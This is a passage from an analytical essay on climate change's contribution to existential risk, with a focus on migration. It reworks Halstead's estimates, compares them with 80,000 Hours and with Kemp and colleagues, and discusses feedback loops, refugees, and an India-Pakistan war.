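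Direct deaths also fall short of the about 800 million that would count as a global catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) cites one of the highest projections, the Climate Vulnerable Forum's figure of 3.4 million deaths a year by 2100 if climate change goes unchecked. At that rate, 340 million people would die over a century.

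If these estimates are roughly right, climate change could threaten civilisation only by making another risk worse. Halstead thinks the main candidate is war between great powers, which could push them to build and use new weapons. He considers four ways warming might cause such a war: disputes over water, economic losses, civil conflict and mass migration.

The evidence for water wars is weak. Halstead cites research that found only one outright war over water, between two Mesopotamian cities about 4,500 years ago, but more than 3,600 water treaties between AD 805 and 1984. Halstead also cites the commission that manages the Indus river for India and Pakistan, which had survived several wars, but India suspended the underlying treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir. The two countries fought for four days in May. The militants' attack set off that crisis, not a shortage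 of water or an influx of migrants.

### How many extra people would move?

Halstead estimates displacement and migration separately. For displacement, the calculation starts from river floods, which Halstead guesses displace about 5 million people a year, half of the total for all floods. A 2021 study by Kam and colleagues found that each further degree of warming raises the risk of such displacement by 50%. Warming of 4°C is about three degrees more than today, so the increase would be

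5 million × 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 million people a year.

Halstead treats the estimate that assumes nobody builds better flood defences as a very high upper bound. If countries adapt, coastal flooding affects only about 300,000 more people a year when the sea rises by a metre instead of 30 cm. Overall, Halstead guesses that there would be a few million extra displacements a year at 4°C. Three million would be about 5% of the 62 million movements that disasters and conflict caused in 2025.

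The coastal estimate is small compared with migration toward the coast. Between 2000 and 2010, a net 6.5 million people a year moved to coastal regions in Asia, mostly for work. Climate change could therefore reduce total migration if it made coastal cities less attractive.

For migration, Halstead concludes that climate change would increase the number of people moving within their own countries by roughly 10% a year. The figure comes from the World Bank's first *Groundswell* report, in these steps:

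1. Compare two of the World Bank's scenarios, one with 2.4°C of warming by 2050 and one with 1.7°C. The hotter one has about 70 million more internal climate migrants.
2. Spread them over the 30 years from 2020 to 2050, which gives 2.3 million a year.
3. Estimate how many people migrate internally in a normal year. The world had about 740 million internal migrants in 2009, roughly three times the number of international migrants. The number of international migrants was growing by about 6 million a year, so Halstead multiplied this by three to get 18 million.
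4. Divide 2.3 million by 18 million. The result is about 13%, which Halstead gives as 12% and later rounds to 10%.

The third step is the weakest. The 6 million is the yearly growth in the number of people living abroad, after subtracting those who died or went home, so it is lower than the number who moved. Tripling it also assumes that internal migrants come and go at the same rate as international ones, but moving within a country is cheaper and easier to reverse. About 8 million Americans moved to another state in 2022, so the United States, with 4% of the world's people, would account for nearly half of the 18 million.

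If just 1% of the world's people moved to another region of their country each year, the total would be about 80 million. The extra 2.3 million would then be an increase of 3%.

The first step has the opposite problem, because it measures only the effect of 0.7°C of additional warming by 2050 and leaves out the migration that would happen in the cooler scenario. It also isn't an estimate for 4°C. One could include all the migration the World Bank attributes to climate change by using the high-end totals from its two reports, 143 million and 216 million.

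| Extra internal migrants a year | If 18 million normally move | If 80 million normally move |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 million (0.7°C of additional warming) | 13% | 3% |
| 4.8 million (all climate change, three regions) | 26% | 6% |
| 7.2 million (all climate change, six regions) | 40% | 9% |

The two problems partly cancel out, so the 10% figure could be about right by luck. Halstead doesn't rely heavily on it and warns that it could be much too high or much too low, partly because the World Bank's model leaves out improvements in crop technology.

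### From migrants to a war between nuclear powers

Halstead finds it hard to see how climate change could matter much to a war between the United States and China or Russia. Those rivalries concern Taiwan, the balance of power and the countries on Russia's border. A war between India and Pakistan is a more plausible case. Both countries have nuclear weapons, they dispute their border, and about 40% of workers in each work in farming. Halstead also considers India and China, but thinks climate change would matter less there because China is richer and better able to adapt.

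Migration could contribute to a war between India and Pakistan if migrants added to unrest within either country and it spread, or if refugees crossed the border and caused a dispute directly. The evidence on migration and violence makes it doubtful that migrants add to unrest in most places, but civil conflict does seem to lead to disputes between states. A 2008 study by Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz found that a civil war raised the chance of a military dispute between two states by 50% to 80%.

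Halstead's estimate of the resulting existential risk works roughly like a chain of four numbers:

R = G × s × v × c.

G is the existential risk from great power war this century, s is the share of it that comes from India and Pakistan, v is the share of their risk of war that comes from civil conflict, and c is the share of that civil conflict due to climate change. Halstead cites researcher Stephen Clare's estimate of 1% to 2% for G. Most of that is the risk that rival powers would develop and use weapons such as engineered diseases.

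Halstead's best guess for the final risk is on the order of 1 in 100,000, and the pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000. In the pessimistic version, civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between India and Pakistan, and climate change for a third of the civil conflict. Their rivalry accounts for between 10% and 30% of the risk from great power war, depending on the weapon or technology involved. With G at 1.5% and s at 20%, this gives

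0.015 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

Halstead's own pessimistic figure is five times higher, presumably because it also includes India and China and other gloomy assumptions.

More moderate inputs give a result close to the best guess. Suppose that India and Pakistan account for 5% of the risk from great power war and civil conflict for 10% of their risk of war. Most of the experts whom Mach and colleagues consulted attributed about 10% of past civil conflict risk to climate. Then

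0.015 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000075, or about 1 in 130,000.

### Making the migration link ten times stronger

Migration doesn't have its own number in this chain because it is only one of the ways in which climate change could cause civil conflict. Suppose again, as in the earlier estimate for civil wars, that a fifth of the climate effect works through migration. If that fifth were ten times stronger, the whole climate effect would be

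0.8 + (0.2 × 10) = 2.8 times as large.

| Estimate | Original risk | With migration ten times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate inputs | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| Pessimistic inputs for India and Pakistan | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Halstead's best guess | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Halstead's pessimistic estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 360 |

So if the migration input were ten times too low, correcting it would less than triple the estimated risk. Even if all of the climate effect worked through migration, the moderate estimate would rise only to 1 in 13,000. The result would be more worrying if several other inputs were also too low, because the errors would multiply.

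Refugees could raise the risk even without any civil conflict in the country that receives them. Salehyan (2008) found that, between pairs of countries, 100,000 additional refugees raised the yearly chance of a military dispute from about 1.2% to 2.2%. If the chance of war rose in proportion, a refugee flow of that size between India and Pakistan would add about 0.06 percentage points to existential risk, using the moderate inputs. If there were a 1% chance that climate change would cause such a flow and that it would last all century, the added risk would be about 1 in 160,000.

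That would nearly double the moderate estimate, so cross-border migration could matter about as much as all the civil conflict that climate change causes. But the calculation is probably too pessimistic, because most of the disputes in Salehyan's data stopped well short of war and the refugees had mostly fled violence. India and Pakistan also have far more disputes than an average pair of countries, so one extra percentage point would be a smaller proportional increase for them.

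### The view of 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours puts the indirect existential risk from climate change at roughly 1 in 10,000, ten times Halstead's best guess. Migration is the first indirect route it discusses. It expects warming to increase migration and thinks this could lead to instability, mainly by raising the risk of great power war. It considers the size of the effect very hard to estimate and gives no separate number for it.

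The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess. A reader commenting on a copy of the profile that 80,000 Hours posted to the Effective Altruism Forum quotes an earlier version that put the indirect risk at about 1 in 1,000. The estimate fell tenfold without a new calculation, which suggests that the difference between it and Halstead's estimate means little.

In October 2024, 80,000 Hours stopped ranking climate change among the world's most pressing problems and placed it alongside global health. It did so partly because warming above 4°C had become less likely and partly because spending on climate had nearly doubled, to about $1.3 trillion a year. The second reason is about where an extra person can do the most good, so the lower ranking doesn't imply an equally large drop in the estimated danger.

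### The case that the risk is much higher

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers have neglected the worst climate scenarios and that there are good reasons to suspect a global catastrophe is possible. They set the threshold higher than this report does, at the death of a quarter of humanity, and call the loss of a tenth "decimation". They give four reasons for concern:

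- Climate change contributed to the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- It could trigger other disasters, such as international war, or help diseases spread.
- It could put many countries under strain at once, from lost land, failed harvests and economic damage, until their systems fail together.
- It could prevent humanity from recovering from another disaster, such as nuclear war.

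Migration matters most to the third of these. Kemp and colleagues project that about 2 billion people will live at mean annual temperatures above 29°C by around 2070 in a scenario with fairly high emissions and fast population growth. These areas overlap strikingly with countries that are politically fragile today, and some of the affected countries have nuclear weapons or laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. Kemp and colleagues warn that a "belt of instability" could form if the fragile countries don't become more stable.

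The map measures exposure, so it can't show migration or collapse. It also combines a climate projection for 2070 with political conditions in 2021, and a map of fragile states from fifty years earlier would have been a poor guide to the present.

Past collapses are also poor evidence that unprecedented heat would cause harm, though such harm remains possible. Halstead points out that most studies of pre-industrial Europe and Asia link war and population decline to cold periods, not warm ones, and that the link between climate and war in Europe faded as farming improved.

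*Assessing climate change's contribution to global catastrophic risk* (Beard, Holt and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument about systems that fail together in more detail. It proposes a framework rather than a probability estimate. The framework is for studying which vital systems a disaster would damage, how the damage would spread and why people might fail to stop it. The paper also describes a possible "global systems death spiral", in which social and ecological collapse make each other worse.

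A small feedback loop might start with a drought that drives farmers into a city. The newcomers overload the city's services, the government loses authority, and officials stop maintaining the canals that the remaining farmers depend on. The next drought does more damage and drives out more people, even if it is no more severe than the first.

Political reactions to the effects of climate change could lead to more warming. *Why the impacts of climate change may make us less likely to reduce emissions* argues that warming could increase inequality, migration and conflict, which could in turn weaken support for climate policy. The evidence from European elections makes a political reaction to migration plausible, but climate change seems to have sent few people across borders so far, and cheap renewable energy reduces emissions under governments of all kinds.

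*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defends the more modest position that the risk of climate-driven collapse is "non-negligible", but does not give a probability. This claim is hard to dispute but also hard to use, because both Halstead's 1 in 100,000 and a risk of 1 in 20 could count as non-negligible when the stakes are this high.

### Does multiplying the links miss the danger?

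In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that researchers should study catastrophes, but objected to the map's high-emission scenario, which assumes that the world will still rely heavily on coal and have no climate policy in 2100. They also warned that fascist movements have used fears of environmental catastrophe to oppose immigration, so exaggerating the danger can also do harm.

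In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that severe warming could still happen if the Earth responds more strongly to emissions than expected, and that even moderate warming could cause a disaster in a fragile world. They divide the risk into five layers, namely emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. Even if each layer had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and they were all independent, they say, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere would be

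1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or about 5%.

This is nearly 5,000 times Halstead's best guess for the existential risk. The two numbers measure different outcomes, since humanity could recover from a catastrophe that isn't existential, but most of the gap arises because every link in Halstead's chain has to happen, while one failure is enough in the five-layer calculation.

The chain seems closer to the truth for these layers. High emissions do no harm unless the climate responds, and a hotter climate kills few people if societies cope. The 5% also depends on the assumed 99%. If each layer had a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the risk would be 1 in 2,000.

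There is a better objection to multiplying the links. A simple chain has no loops, so it leaves out war that causes more migration, or migration that weakens a government and makes the next shock worse. Suppose that each round of damage causes a further round g times as large. The total is then

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g)

times the original damage, provided that g is less than 1. If g is 0.5, feedback doubles the damage. If g reaches 1, the damage grows without limit until something else stops it, which is roughly what a death spiral means.

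If risk grew in proportion to damage, feedback would have to multiply the damage by 100 to raise Halstead's 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which requires a g of 0.99. Recent shocks have mostly died out, which suggests that g is normally well below that. World food prices roughly doubled between 2004 and 2011, and this contributed to riots and the fall of some governments but not to a global collapse. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours post similarly argues that the farming disruption people expect from climate change is within the range of shocks the world already survives.

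Opponents could reply that g isn't fixed. A country can handle drought more easily when its neighbours have spare food and stable governments, so g could rise sharply if many countries were in trouble at once. Nobody has measured g for the whole world, and measurements from ordinary years couldn't establish its value in a much worse one.

### Would the same reasoning make everything catastrophic?

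Halstead objects that arguments about cascades prove too much. If climate change adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to existential risk through long chains of consequences, then bad housing regulation or the war on drugs should do so too, because they also make countries poorer and less stable. Adding up all such problems would make existential catastrophe almost certain, and a world that fragile would probably never have reached its present level of technology.

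This reply is a strong objection to a cascade risk of 1 in 100, because a hundred independent problems that each carried that risk would give a 63% chance of existential catastrophe. It isn't a strong objection to 80,000 Hours' estimate of 1 in 10,000, because a hundred independent problems at that level would give a total risk of only 1%.

Climate change also differs from housing policy because it affects nearly every country at once and lasts for centuries, which makes simultaneous failures more likely. Halstead adds that the report already includes cascades, such as civil conflict that leads to a war between states, so adding more might not change much.

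Perhaps the best reason to put the risk above 1 in 100,000 is that the approach could be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Halstead has missed something important, and that the true risk in that case is 1 in 100. The combined risk is then about 1 in 9,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of being wrong. An estimate much below 1 in 10,000 therefore requires more confidence than so little research seems to justify.

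If climate change added 1 in 10,000 to existential risk and a fifth of that came through migration, climate migration would add 1 in 50,000. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the total existential risk this century at about 1 in 6, so migration would account for roughly 0.01% of it.

### Assessments from 2025

Some recent assessments are much more alarming. In January 2025, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and researchers at the University of Exeter published *Planetary Solvency*. The worst category in its table of risks combines 3°C of warming by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths and the failure of many states. The death figure is a threshold used to define the category's severity, not a model's estimate. The timing is also extreme, since current policies imply 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

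The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* surveyed more than 900 experts about which risks would be most severe. They ranked involuntary migration eighth over the next two years but left it out of the top ten for the next ten years, a list on which they put extreme weather first and shortages of natural resources fourth. Their answers suggest that they see migration mainly as a near-term political problem, although they were ranking severity, not the chance of collapse.

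### How each side ranks migration, famine and direct deaths

Migration isn't the leading concern on either side.

| Assessment | Direct deaths | Food and famine | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead | Large, but far short of extinction | The most important link from climate change to civil conflict | One of several possible causes of conflict, with an unclear effect |
| 80,000 Hours | Very unlikely to exceed a billion, even in the worst 1% of scenarios | Serious, but adaptation should prevent a collapse | A possible cause of instability and war |
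| Kemp and colleagues | Mass deaths from several causes are possible | One of the main dangers | Part of a wider chain of failures |

Kemp and colleagues name famine, extreme weather, war and disease, but not migration, as the "four horsemen" of a climate catastrophe. The commenters on the 80,000 Hours post who take cascades seriously also begin with sudden food shortages, and treat migration as one of the consequences, along with starvation and conflict.

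The order is reasonable, because failed harvests can cause deaths, migration, and unrest among people who stay. Migration adds a separate danger only when the movement itself does harm. However, one of the same commenters points out that the line between direct and indirect effects is blurred. If a drought weakens a government that then blocks food aid, the resulting deaths are partly a direct effect of the climate and partly political.

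### What changes with extreme warming

Halstead put the chance of 4°C of warming under 2022 policies at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. Kemp and colleagues stress the uncertainty about how strongly the Earth responds to carbon dioxide. They cite an 18% chance that doubling its concentration would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C.

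Migration becomes a larger part of the problem as the world warms, because people run out of ways to adapt at home. 80,000 Hours suggests that 6°C of warming could make hot regions unliveable without air conditioning and force hundreds of millions of people to move. In the most extreme scenario, where clouds over the oceans break up and the world warms by 13°C, outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics. One expert's best guess was that hundreds of millions of people would die. Many more would presumably have to move, and the death toll would depend heavily on whether other countries let them in.

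A sudden change in the climate could be dangerous at lower temperatures. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa, on which hundreds of millions of farmers depend. Halstead put the chance of collapse at 1% to 5% with 4°C of warming but thought that models understate it. A 2025 study by Drijfhout and colleagues supports that caution. In simulations that run beyond 2100, the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of those with high emissions and 37% of those with intermediate emissions. These shares aren't probabilities, because the models could all have the same flaws.

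A failed monsoon would probably kill more people through hunger than through anything migrants did, and many of the poorest couldn't afford to leave.

People would have more time to respond to rising seas. If the West Antarctic ice sheet collapsed, the sea could rise by about 5 metres in a century and flood many large cities. If this forced 500 million people to move, the average would be 5 million a year, fewer than moved to Asia's coasts each year in the 2000s. The cost would be immense, but governments could foresee the flooding decades ahead.

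### Could migration do lasting damage?

In an assessment of long-run risk, a disaster matters most if humanity can't recover from it. Past mass migrations suggest that societies usually recover from them. By 1950, for example, West Germany had taken in about 8 million people expelled from farther east, roughly one in six of its inhabitants. The country was in ruins, yet its economy grew quickly over the next two decades.

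The partition of India in 1947 is a more worrying example. About 15 million people fled across the new borders, and between several hundred thousand and two million died. India and Pakistan have been hostile ever since, and both now have nuclear weapons. But partition and the dispute over Kashmir explain the hostility better than migration does. Refugees settled in both countries while the border remained in dispute.

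Migration might also do lasting damage by changing politics. If fear of migrants brought authoritarian parties to power in many countries, those countries might cooperate less on preventing war or pandemics. 80,000 Hours considers weaker cooperation one of the main ways climate change could make other risks worse. For the damage to be permanent, though, the authoritarian governments would have to stay in power for generations or fail to prevent a disaster that other governments would have stopped. I know of no good estimate of how likely either is.

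Migration could help or hinder recovery from another disaster. Kemp and colleagues use the term "latent risk" for a problem that is manageable in stable times but becomes dire after a catastrophe. Crowded camps could be an example, because they depend on food and medicine from elsewhere. If a nuclear war cut off those supplies, people in the camps would be among the first to die. Earlier migration could also concentrate more people in a few large cities, which would be hard to feed without trade.

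But survivors would also need to move. After a nuclear war, smoke could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years, most severely in the north, and people would have a better chance near working farms and ports. A hotter climate would leave them fewer good places to go. Halstead and 80,000 Hours expect extreme warming to make rebuilding harder, and 80,000 Hours adds that a world that had burned its fossil fuels would lack an easy source of energy. Closed borders and impassable roads would then probably do more lasting harm than migration.
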